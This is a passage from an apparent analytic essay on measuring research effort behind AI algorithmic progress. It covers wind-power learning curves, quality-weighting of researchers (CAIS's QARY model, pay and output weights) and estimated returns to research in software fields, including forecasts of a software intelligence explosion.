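where r is annual research spending, x is the number of years before research becomes useful, and δ is the share of old knowledge that loses its value each year. The team set the lag at two years and the loss at 3% a year.

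They chose these values from a wide range in the literature. Estimates for commercial research suggested lags of three to five years and losses of more than 10% a year, while a study of Japanese solar cells found lags of two to three years. After twenty years, a research project retains 54% of its value if the loss is 3% a year, but only 12% if it is 10%. Bettencourt and colleagues, by contrast, added up all past funding without any loss.

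Klaassen and colleagues found that wind turbine costs fell by 5.4% with each doubling of capacity and by 12.6% with each doubling of the knowledge stock. Doubling both would cut costs by about 17%. Doubling the knowledge stock and doubling the number of turbines cost different amounts, so these percentages alone don't show whether a dollar of research achieves more than a dollar of construction subsidy.

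The estimates come from only 34 observations, 14 from Denmark and ten from each of the other two countries. The team pooled them because single-country estimates often imply, implausibly, that research makes a technology more expensive. They then tested whether learning rates differed between countries, found no significant difference, and concluded that learning depends on the technology and not the country. With so few observations, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

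A review of wind policy gives reason to suspect that funding totals miss differences in research quality. British research money went mainly to turbines of more than three megawatts, while the main British subsidy scheme supported turbines of 300 to 750 kilowatts. In the 1970s Germany spent heavily on very large turbines, drawing on aerospace knowledge, and the programme failed. Its later success came from small turbines built on engineering and shipbuilding knowledge. Danish research led to reliable small turbines that other countries bought. A knowledge stock based on research funding counts a dollar spent on a failed giant turbine the same as a dollar spent on a successful small one. A headcount has the same weakness, since it isn't adjusted for quality either.

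Countries also benefited from research done abroad. More than 95% of the turbines in the United Kingdom were imported, mostly from Denmark, and Germany bought nearly 40% of its capacity from Denmark. British costs therefore fell partly because of Danish research, but the model compares them with British research spending. The team also did not include private research as a separate factor, and acknowledged that this might have led them to overestimate the effect of public research. They cited a global estimate that private spending on wind research between 1974 and 1999 was about 75% higher than public spending.

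Later studies agree more on the direction of the result than on its size. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, compared a range of electricity technologies and generally found higher learning rates for research than for production. Odam and de Vries (2019) used wind power patents in place of public research spending in four European countries and obtained consistent learning rates. This gives some support to the choice of proxy, but patents and spending could both reflect the same upward trend, so it doesn't show that either caused costs to fall.

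Estimated learning rates also depend on how performance is measured. *Mills of progress grind slowly?*, a study from the Technical University of Munich, used data from seven European countries and measured the lifetime cost of each unit of wind electricity. It reports learning-by-doing rates of 2–3% and learning-by-searching rates of 7–9%. When the researchers split this cost into parts, they found learning in capacity factors (how much electricity a turbine produces relative to its maximum) but no significant learning in the cost of installing turbines, which Klaassen and colleagues had measured. The study also notes that published learning rates for onshore wind differ by about 40 percentage points.

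The type of research can matter as much as the total funding. According to a workshop summary from the National Academies Press, the cost of Japanese solar panels barely fell during basic research and development, and fell quickly only after significant funding went into applied research. The summary also mentions technologies that became more expensive with experience, including American and French nuclear reactors. These uncertainties matter because some economists use learning curves to recommend budgets. For example, in *Experiments with a methodology to model the role of R&D expenditures*, Miketa and Schrattenholzer put a two-factor learning curve into a model of the world's electricity supply to calculate the best level of research support. Nordhaus warned that if learning rates are too high, such models will favour the wrong technologies.

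### What a funding series for AI would need

A funding series for AI algorithms would have to include private money, because public budgets alone give the wrong growth rate when the private share changes. If private spending were always 75% above public spending, as in the wind estimate, leaving it out would not affect the growth rate. But suppose that public funding starts at $100 million and grows by 5% a year, while private funding starts at $10 million and grows by 50% a year. After ten years, public funding is $163 million and private funding is $577 million. Total funding has grown by 21% a year, about four times the 5% rate an analyst would calculate from public budgets. The National Science Foundation budgets in the 2014 count also leave out private money.

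The series would also need annual figures that go back far enough to calculate cumulative totals. Under steady growth, cumulative spending grows at the same rate as annual spending only if the total includes all past spending. If spending grows by 20% a year and the records begin partway through, the recorded total grows by 120% between the first year and the second, and still grows by 24% a year after ten years, because it omits everything spent earlier. Annual figures also let analysts try different lags and rates of loss. These choices don't affect growth rates if spending has grown steadily for a long time, but they matter after a sudden boom or cut.

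Finally, the series would have to keep research separate from hardware. The IEA's energy figures include demonstration projects, which are full-scale installations built to show that a technology works. The nearest equivalent in AI is the training run for a finished model, which can cost a great deal without testing many new ideas. Suppose a company spends $50 million on research staff and $50 million on chips in one year, then $60 million and $150 million in the next. Its total spending grows by a factor of 2.1, but its staff spending grows by a factor of only 1.2. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year, the implied return is about 1.5 using total spending and about 6 using staff spending.

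Leaving out all spending on chips would exclude the chips researchers use to test ideas. The accounts would therefore need to separate spending on staff, experimental compute, and the compute used to train and serve finished models, which AI companies' published figures rarely do. Staff spending would still need to be divided by wages, because a budget can double when a company hires twice as many researchers or when it pays the same researchers twice as much.

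## Weighting researchers by quality

Dividing a research budget by a wage gives the number of researchers, but not how much weight each should get. Analysts can ask experts to judge these weights, infer them from pay, or calculate them from what the researchers have produced. These approaches can give different growth rates for the same workforce, and therefore different estimates of the returns to research effort.

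### Weights from expert judgement

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly defines a QARY, which the 2014 and 2015 texts did not. It presents models for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that wanted to compare programmes for drawing students into safety research. The models were therefore meant to estimate the value of safety work rather than to explain algorithmic progress.

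One QARY is 2,000 hours of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Hours that differ from this standard count for more or less.

| Factor | What a weight of 1 means | Other weights in the model |
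|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | research scientist | professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | average for machine learning | 1.5 for PhD students in a university group, 10 for a "talented" scientist |
| Relevance of the topic | adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans, 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |
| Productivity | career peak | about 0.5 midway through a PhD |
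| Timing | research done now | 0.8 for research done a year from now |
| Staying in AI | certain to stay | the probability of still being in the field |

Trojans are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger. Each of the first three weights is an exchange rate. If CAIS would give up ten hours of an engineer's work for one otherwise similar hour of a scientist's, the engineer's weight is 0.1.

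The model multiplies the factors together and adds up the result over a sixty-year period:

QARYs per person = s · a · ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

Here s is the weight for researcher type, a is ability, h is research labour as a fraction of full time, r is relevance, p is productivity, d is the discount for later work, and k is the probability of staying in AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

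The post illustrates this with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would work from graduation in year 2 until year 60. With the programme they work on adversarial robustness, and without it they work on something of no relevance. If all the other weights are 1, the programme produces

10 × 0.02 × (60 − 2) = 11.6 QARYs

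or 58 per million dollars. This leaves out discounting, which makes an enormous difference. At the model's standard rate of 20% a year, the 58 years of work are worth only

∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8^t dt ≈ 2.9 years

and the programme produces less than 0.6 QARYs. For the real programmes in the post, discounting, early-career productivity and people leaving the field together reduced the estimates by factors of about 20 to 70.

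Weighting can also make the number of QARYs much larger than the number of calendar years worked. In one example, a funder pays $500,000 for a talented scientist to spend a year on trojans. Ability and relevance each contribute a factor of 10, so the year counts as 100 QARYs before discounting and productivity reduce it to 84. In another, $250,000 pays for an equally talented PhD student to work on the same topic for five years, which produces only 8.7 QARYs.

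A commenter doubted that funding one scientist could be equivalent to so many years of research. The replies explained the two factors of 10, and gave a rough calculation for the student:

5 years × 0.1 × 10 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 12.5

The last two factors are for productivity and discounting, and according to the reply, more exact values would bring the result down to about the model's figure. This explains the arithmetic, but the commenter's doubt was about the weights. Another commenter looked at the published code, found every ability parameter set to 1, and asked where the factor of 10 came from. A third asked which inputs reflected CAIS's own views and which came from evidence. The post describes most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses based on surveys of practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff.

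One reply defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students on the grounds that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. But scientists have had more years to collect citations, so the gap in research quality per year is presumably smaller. The weighting may also count inexperience twice. If students have fewer citations partly because they are inexperienced, a weight of 0.1 already accounts for inexperience, and the productivity factor reduces their contribution again for the same reason.

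### Which weights suit algorithmic progress

A count of effort on algorithms would need a completely different relevance weight. A researcher who invents a more efficient training method might have a relevance of 0 in the CAIS model, even though the count should include exactly this work. Relevance is also the most contentious weight. According to the post, choosing between two plausible views of it could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of a thousand.

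Time discounting would distort a historical count even more. CAIS chose a 20% discount because subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many later ones. CAIS also considers 30% plausible and acknowledges that others might prefer later research, when better models and concepts will be available. If an analyst applied the 20% discount to a field whose workforce grows by 25% a year, effort would appear constant, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

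If we leave out relevance, discounting and the probability of staying in AI, the talented scientist's year counts as roughly 10 QARYs instead of 84. The student's five years count as about 2.5 (5 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5).

CAIS's weights for different types of researcher could carry over, but its weight of 0.1 for engineers is hard to justify in a field where much of the progress depends on making large experiments work. The choice of weight also affects growth rates. Suppose a laboratory with 20 scientists and 80 engineers hires another 100 engineers. Its headcount doubles, but with CAIS's weights its effort rises by 36%, from 28 to 38. If engineers had a weight of 0.5, it would rise by 83%, from 60 to 110. If CAIS's weight of 10 for professors partly reflects the work of students in their groups, including those students separately would count some of their work twice.

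### Weights from pay

Economists usually avoid choosing weights by hand. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, divided research spending by a wage for skilled workers:

S = R / w

R is research spending, w is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and S is the number of effective researchers. If all the spending goes to salaries, each researcher counts in proportion to their pay. Bloom and colleagues saw this as an advantage over a headcount, because if laboratories hire the most talented people first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to S.

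An invented example shows the difficulty. A company employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each, and the skilled wage is $150,000. The company has

(100 × $300,000) / $150,000 = 200 effective researchers

If competitors then bid up the researchers' pay to $600,000 while the skilled wage stays the same, the company counts as having 400 effective researchers, even though the same people are doing the same work. The analyst could divide by the average pay of AI researchers instead, but this gives 100 both before and after the raise, and would still give 100 if the company replaced all its staff with better-paid and better researchers. The choice of wage therefore determines whether a general rise in AI pay counts as a rise in quality.

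Weighting researchers by quality can change the return considerably. If algorithmic efficiency triples and the number of researchers doubles each year, the return is about 1.6 using headcount. If pay also rises by 30% a year relative to the skilled wage, the number of effective researchers grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and the return falls to about 1.15.

Bloom and colleagues also had to decide whose spending to include. One of their examples is Moore's law, in the original sense that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. Their main estimate is that the number of effective researchers behind this growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The table below shows how the result changes depending on whose spending is included. The last column divides 35% by the growth rate of effort.

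| Spending included | Rise in effective researchers | Growth per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: company spending weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad: all spending by chip companies, with conglomerates given less weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

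Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its later growth came in large part from gaining share within the industry. Treating that growth as representative would overestimate how much the whole field's research effort grew. A young AI company's growth could be misleading in the same way.

### When pay reflects quality

Pay is a good measure of research quality when employers can tell how good researchers are and compete for them, and when researchers care mainly about money. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* examines companies that let their researchers take part in open science. Researchers who enjoy this may accept lower pay for it. The paper also argues that these companies tend to employ better researchers. Comparing salaries between employers can therefore make some of the best researchers look worse than they are. Salaries would likewise understate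 the quality of AI researchers who take a pay cut to work at a university instead of a company.

AI researchers' pay can also rise because demand for them grows faster than universities can train them, even if none of them gets better at research. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato built a model of economic growth around scarce talent, fitted it to Danish data, and found that research subsidies do less than standard models predict. If a subsidy mostly raises the pay of existing researchers, dividing the extra money by an ordinary skilled wage will greatly overstate the extra effort.

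Offers far above normal research pay, like those AI companies made to a few well-known researchers in 2025, are especially difficult to interpret. Suppose a company pays someone $15 million a year to leave a competitor that was paying $1.5 million. If researchers are weighted by their pay relative to a skilled wage of $150,000, this person goes from 10 effective researchers to 100 by changing employer, although the field has gained nobody. The company need not believe that the person is worth 100 ordinary researchers. If it spends $1 billion a year on experimental compute, and the new researcher would use that compute 2% better than the next candidate, the difference is worth $20 million. The offer might also reflect what the person knows about the competitor's methods. Relative pay within one laboratory in the same year is better evidence of relative ability, because a general shortage affects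 everyone's pay.

Following people as they change jobs is one way to separate ability from scarcity. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) used a survey of American graduates that records both their earnings and whether their work is research. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu combined this with changes in the spread of earnings, and estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while research's share of the labour force roughly tripled. Adjusted for ability, the share therefore grew by a factor of only about 1.5 (3 × 0.51 ≈ 1.5).

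They attribute the fall mainly to the expansion of higher education. As more people went to college, the average graduate became less able, and so did the average researcher, although selection among graduates slightly raised the quality of researchers. Dividing by a graduate wage doesn't capture this fall if the ability of other graduates falls by the same proportion, because researchers' pay and the graduate wage then fall together and their ratio doesn't change. Bloom and colleagues recognised the problem in a footnote, repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of the graduate wage, and got similar results.

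The correction matters for forecasts because the long-run growth rate in Ekerdt and Wu's models rose by a factor of 1.85 when they stopped attributing the fall in researchers' ability to ideas becoming harder to find. In the research production function, this means that the return to quality-adjusted effort is 1.85 times the return to headcount. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including a particular shape for the distribution of ability. Ekerdt and Wu also had survey data on earnings only from 1992 onwards, so they had to extend their estimates back to 1960.

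There is also some direct evidence that rapid expansion can lower quality. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark fell substantially when the country expanded its PhD programmes after 2002 (reported in Ekerdt and Wu). This may not apply to AI, because a field that suddenly becomes prestigious and well paid can attract excellent physicists and mathematicians. Average quality could then rise even as the workforce grows quickly.

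How an analyst handles quality also changes the meaning of λ, the exponent on research labour. If L is a headcount, λ is below 1 both because researchers duplicate one another's work and because later recruits may be less able. If L is in QARYs, λ should reflect only duplication. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations partly because they thought pay had already accounted for falling talent. Combining a QARY series with a low λ taken from headcount data would count the same decline in ability twice.

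### Weights from output

Weighting researchers by quality matters because they seem to differ a great deal in productivity. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a nationally representative survey of professors who do research to estimate how productive they believe themselves to be, based on what they would be willing to pay for more funding and more time. The estimated distribution is highly skewed, with a small number of professors far more productive than the rest. These estimates depend on the professors' beliefs about themselves and on a model of their choices, and they don't cover company staff, so they don't provide weights for AI laboratories.

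When researchers differ widely in quality, a headcount is a less accurate measure of one laboratory's effort than of the whole field's. Suppose that one researcher in a hundred is worth 100 ordinary ones. A laboratory of 50 people supplies 50 QARYs a year without such a person and 149 with one. In a field of 10,000 people, these differences mostly average out.

Part of the inequality in output between AI researchers may come from "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Taste is more valuable when compute is scarce. If two teams can each run 100 experiments a year, and 10% of one team's ideas work but only 2% of the other's, the first team makes five times as many discoveries. Hiring similar people onto the second team won't help if it can still run only 100 experiments. Taste is also hard to capture with a sum of individual weights. A research leader whose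 choice of direction doubles the output of 50 people adds as much as 50 more researchers would, but only while leading those 50 people.

Papers and citations can be used to measure such differences, but in a large, growing field, citations can increase without any improvement in quality. If the number of papers doubles and each still cites 30 others, the total number of citations also doubles. Analysts can correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its year, but the average paper then has the same score every year, which hides any change in average quality. Muehlhauser and Sinick warned that authors can also cite themselves excessively. They suggested that citations to newer papers might equally indicate rapid progress or a fashion.

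Another way to measure science is to count only work above a quality threshold. In a 1961 book, the historian Derek de Solla Price compared such measures over long periods, mostly 300 years or more. According to a National Science Foundation summary of his results, quoted by Muehlhauser and Sinick, science as a whole doubled about every 15 years, while measures of higher-quality science grew more slowly and measures of lower-quality science grew faster.

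| What Price measured | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality science | 20 years | 3.5% | 8-fold |
| All science | 15 years | 4.7% | 16-fold |
| Lower-quality science | 10 years | 7.2% | 64-fold |

For any given rate of progress, the implied return using the higher-quality measure is twice the return using the lower-quality one. If H is the amount of higher-quality science and N the amount of all science, these doubling times also imply that

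H ∝ N^(15/20) = N^0.75

so when science doubles, good science grows by only about 68%. These can only be rough regularities. Lower-quality science would double its share of the total every 30 years, and over 300 years this would increase the share about a thousandfold. There is also no particular reason to expect the same exponent in AI, which has grown much faster than science as a whole.

### The circularity problem

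Judging researchers by their output causes a more basic problem when the aim is to explain that output. Suppose 100 researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 50% in one year, and 200 researchers raise it by the same percentage the next year. An analyst who judges quality by results will conclude that the average researcher has become half as good, and that effort has stayed at 100 QARYs. Another could conclude that researchers are as good as before but ideas have become twice as hard to find. Both conclusions fit the figures for progress and headcount equally well.

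In general, let average quality q be the growth rate of efficiency divided by the number of researchers:

q = g_A / L

The number of QARYs supplied per year is then

Q = q · L = g_A

When Q replaces L in the research production function, the equation becomes

g_A = Q^λ · A^(−β)

This holds exactly if λ = 1 and β = 0, whatever the data. Because of how quality is defined, the analyst would always find that doubling QARYs doubles the rate of progress and that ideas never get harder to find.

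In the American data, the estimated decline in researcher quality depends heavily on how quality is measured. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, which is the growth rate of the economy's productivity divided by the number of effective researchers, fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s. A purely output-based measure of quality would imply that researchers had become one-eighth as good. Ekerdt and Wu estimate from earnings that researchers became about half as good over a similar period. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, falling ability accounts for about a third of the decline in research productivity on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 / ln 8), and most of the rest could come from ideas getting harder to find.

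Prizes and citations are partly circular measures of quality too, since committees and other researchers reward successful work. The 2014 count used prize share to compare AI and computer science, so it has this problem. Pay is less directly circular, but companies also pay more to people whose earlier ideas turned out well.

Using only earlier results would remove much of the circularity. An analyst could, for example, weight researchers by what they had published up to 2020, then test whether the weighted total predicted progress from 2021 onwards better than a headcount did. But newcomers have no record, and in a fast-growing field they make up a large part of the workforce. The CAIS post says that estimates of ability can reasonably differ by several orders of magnitude once people have publication records, but that nobody could be nearly so confident about students who don't yet have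 them. Publication records also partly reflect luck. If several teams are close to the same discovery, the team that publishes first gets most of the credit, and a weight based on that success will exaggerate how much better its members were than their competitors.

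## Statistical estimates of what added researchers bring

Attempts to use the history of AI to estimate the effect of researchers mostly ignore quality. They compare the number of people, paper authors, or tests that developers run with some measure of progress, and the results depend heavily on which measure they use.

### Researchers and computing power as joint inputs

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, relate AI output to both people and computers. They use the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics:

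Y = Z · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is AI output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and Z is a productivity term for everything else. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more researchers raises output by (1−α)%. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both researchers and computing power doubles output.

Douglas and Verstyuk inferred α from staff pay in the scientific research industry, not from AI data. If markets are competitive, an industry that follows this equation pays a share 1−α of its income to its staff. In 2017, American companies selling scientific research services paid their staff about 80% of value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), which gives α = 0.20 and an exponent of 0.80 on researchers. For the American economy as a whole, α is about 0.45.

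With these exponents, halving the number of researchers cuts output by about 43% (0.5^0.8 ≈ 0.57), while halving computing power cuts it by about 13% (0.5^0.2 ≈ 0.87).

The input data cover much more than AI. L is the number of people in the United States working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists, from 1970 to 2022. K is the country's stock of computers, which Douglas and Verstyuk calculated from yearly investment, the price of computing and the rate of depreciation. If a constant share of these people and computers is devoted to AI, that share becomes part of Z and does not distort the estimates. Douglas and Verstyuk also treat the workers' average quality as constant, on the grounds that pay in these jobs has exceeded average pay by a steady margin since 1970.

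They fitted only the average level of Z for each measure to AI output. The equation accounted for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents, and 66–79% in measures based on benchmarks. As with the clean-energy models, a good fit is expected, because any two series that rise steadily will fit each other fairly well.

### Papers, patents and benchmarks

Over the full period of about five decades, AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled roughly every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this 5:1 ratio by the exponent of 0.2. If computing power, K, doubles every two years, K^0.2 doubles every 2/0.2 = 10 years. But this calculation assumes that the number of researchers stayed constant, and employment in these jobs grew faster than employment in general. If the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, the equation would predict that papers and patents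 double about every seven and a half years.

Benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. One of these measures is an index Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when researchers improve on existing records and when new benchmarks appear, and it gives more weight to benchmarks with many entries. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows 2.3-fold over twelve years, while one that doubles every three years grows 16-fold.

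Some of this gap comes from the different periods the measures cover, because most benchmark series are short and recent. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. But chess ratings also doubled quickly, and they go back well before the recent boom.

The choice of measure greatly affects how important researchers appear. Suppose the exponents still add up to 1, the number of researchers stays constant, and computing power doubles every two years. To match the benchmarks, where output doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, α must be between 0.67 and 0.8. The exponent on researchers is then only 0.2 to 0.33, and halving their number reduces output by 13–21%, not 43%.

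Douglas and Verstyuk suggest a different explanation, that AI's share of computing did not stay constant. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing also rose sixfold, the equation would predict 6^0.2 ≈ 1.4 times as much output, which accounts for little of the sevenfold gap between 16 and 2.3.

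They also cite estimates that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If K grew that fast, K^0.2 would double every 2.5 years and match the benchmarks, although it would no longer match the papers. But that rate may overstate how fast AI's total computing power grew, because developers can also raise compute per milestone model by putting more of their chips into a few large training runs.

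If AI's share of computer scientists rose fourfold, predicted output would rise by a factor of 4^0.8 ≈ 3, compared with 1.3 for a fourfold rise in AI's share of computing. AI's share of computer science papers may have risen fourfold since the 2014 count.

The equation also works better for paper counts than for benchmark results. A laboratory that loses half its staff may well publish fewer papers the next year, but its existing models do not get worse. Douglas and Verstyuk use the best benchmark result so far as Y, so the equation implies that losing half the staff would reduce performance by 43%. They acknowledge in a footnote that if both inputs shrank, they would have to conclude that productivity had risen. The research production function avoids this problem because effort determines how fast efficiency improves, not its level.

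### Returns in individual software fields

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied the research production function to five fields of software. For computer chess, they studied Stockfish, a leading open-source program. The other fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for values that make a logical formula true), and linear programming (finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints).

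| Field | Measure of effort | Measure of progress | Ratio of growth rates | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, from 2013 | tests of proposed changes per day | efficiency grew 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | authors on computer vision and deep learning | training efficiency doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | authors on reinforcement learning | efficiency in use of training experience doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
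| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | authors on the SAT problem | efficiency doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | authors on linear programming | efficiency doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The author counts come from OpenAlex and include each person once, and the ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. Under steady growth, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, or equivalently the doubling time of effort divided by that of efficiency. Multiplying the return by the doubling time of efficiency therefore gives the doubling time of effort. The number of authors doubled every 1.45 × 9 ≈ 13 months in computer vision, but only every 4.17 × 2 ≈ 8.3 years for SAT solvers. SAT solvers have the highest return because the number of authors in the field grew so slowly, even though progress was slower than in computer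 vision.

The rate of progress for SAT solvers is also an indirect estimate. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the two-year doubling of Moore's law and a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

### Why the chess estimate is lower

Chess has much better data than the other fields, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily figures for testing. Stockfish's developers record how much each new version gains in Elo, a rating of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling. Douglas and Verstyuk count about 277 points as one doubling. The same improvement in play therefore counts as 2.8 times as many doublings in Erdil and colleagues' study as in Douglas and Verstyuk's.

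Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio is

55 / 23 ≈ 2.4

But this ratio equals the return only if efficiency grows at a steady rate. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the production function to the whole series, they found λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, and therefore a return of 0.392/0.476 ≈ 0.82. With these exponents we can calculate how quickly the growth rate of efficiency changes:

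λ g_I − β g_A = 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 ≈ −0.17

Here g_I is the growth rate of testing and g_A is the growth rate of efficiency. At the average rates for the period, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about 17% a year. Steady efficiency growth would be only 0.82 × 23% ≈ 19% a year. Stockfish improved faster than this because its developers still had many easy improvements to find. Dividing the growth rates attributes the effect of those improvements to testing.

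Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted model allows for occasional large jumps, so it can fit this one without attributing it to an increase in testing.

The estimate λ = 0.392 implies that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.392). If testing had no effect, a relationship this strong would appear by chance in about one case in 250 (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, the later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with an effect of testing as under a model without one. They considered this evidence weaker than they would like and thought other reasonable assumptions might overturn the result.

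The best estimate of a return in this literature therefore measures effort by tests run, not by researchers. The number of tests depends on how many changes developers propose and on the computing power available to test them, so it reflects experimental compute at least as much as human effort. If a fixed group of developers got faster machines and ran more tests, measured effort would rise but QARYs would not.

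### One observation per field

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values (the prior) and narrows it using the data. Their prior for the return had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, a single growth rate narrowed this interval to between 0.8 and 2.4.

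This is a large reduction in uncertainty, but it assumes the production function is correct, and one observation isn't enough to test that. The choice of prior also affects the results. The central estimates are mostly close to the ratio of growth rates. The exponents remain very uncertain. The 90% interval for λ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so halving the number of researchers might initially slow progress by anywhere from 18% to 98%.

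### How Eth and Davidson use the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use these estimates to ask what would happen if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Research effort would then be proportional to the efficiency of the systems, A, and replacing L with A in the production function gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return is above 1. The estimates for the five fields lie on both sides of 1, and only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it.

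Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because they consider it closest to frontier AI. They see chess as less relevant, partly because the chess program doesn't depend on deep learning, although it has used a small neural network since 2020. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 paper, gives most weight to chess because the chess data is the best. The disagreement matters because one estimate is above the threshold and the other is below it.

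Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, employment in programming in the United States rose 12-fold, while bachelor's degrees in computer science rose 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. These increases correspond to growth of about 7% a year, which gives a return of 28/7 = 4. They call the assumptions questionable, and most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

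They then raise their estimate of the return by up to a factor of two because training efficiency leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software that helps a model use tools. They suggest that entirely new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is a return of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. However, these adjustments increase only the measure of progress. If that measure includes better fine-tuning, the measure of effort should include the people who worked on it. Fine-tuning large language models was a small field that grew quickly, so counting these people could raise the growth rate of effort and lower the estimated return.

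Cunningham and colleagues cite both works as evidence that algorithmic progress has not kept accelerating without added input from AI or other sources. With a fixed number of human researchers, it could do so only if β were below 0, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. The estimate of β for chess is well above 0. Erdil and colleagues allowed only positive values of β in the other four fields, so those estimates don't independently support the claim.

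### What AI researchers think

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if only half as much of some input had been available.

The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents expected the largest loss from a smaller fall in the cost of computing, and the smallest losses from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. They still thought every input had contributed substantially, and they disagreed widely about each one.

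Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents imply the opposite ranking. In their equation, halving the number of researchers reduces output by 43%, while halving computing power reduces it by 13%. But to match earlier surveys, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale, not that there was half as much computing power.

For example, if the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32 in a decade. A fall half as large on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of √32 ≈ 5.7. Computing would then be 5.7 times as expensive at the end of the decade as it actually was, and the same budget would buy less than a fifth as much. With an exponent of 0.2, this reduces output by 29%, which is more than 13% but less than the 43% from halving researchers. The loss would exceed 43% only if the actual cost had fallen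 by a factor of more than 256.

The answers also depend on what respondents meant by progress. In computer vision, the central estimate of the return is 1.4, so if effort had been half as large throughout the decade, efficiency would have ended up about 1.4 doublings lower. Efficiency doubled every nine months, or about 13 times in that decade, so someone who measures progress in doublings would conclude that halving researcher effort reduces progress by only about 11%. The loss is a delay of about 13 months, which is how long the field took to double its number of authors.

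Someone thinking of the final level of efficiency would give a much higher answer, because 1.4 fewer doublings would leave it 62% lower. Researcher effort could therefore rank low and still have a high return, provided that effort was growing fast.

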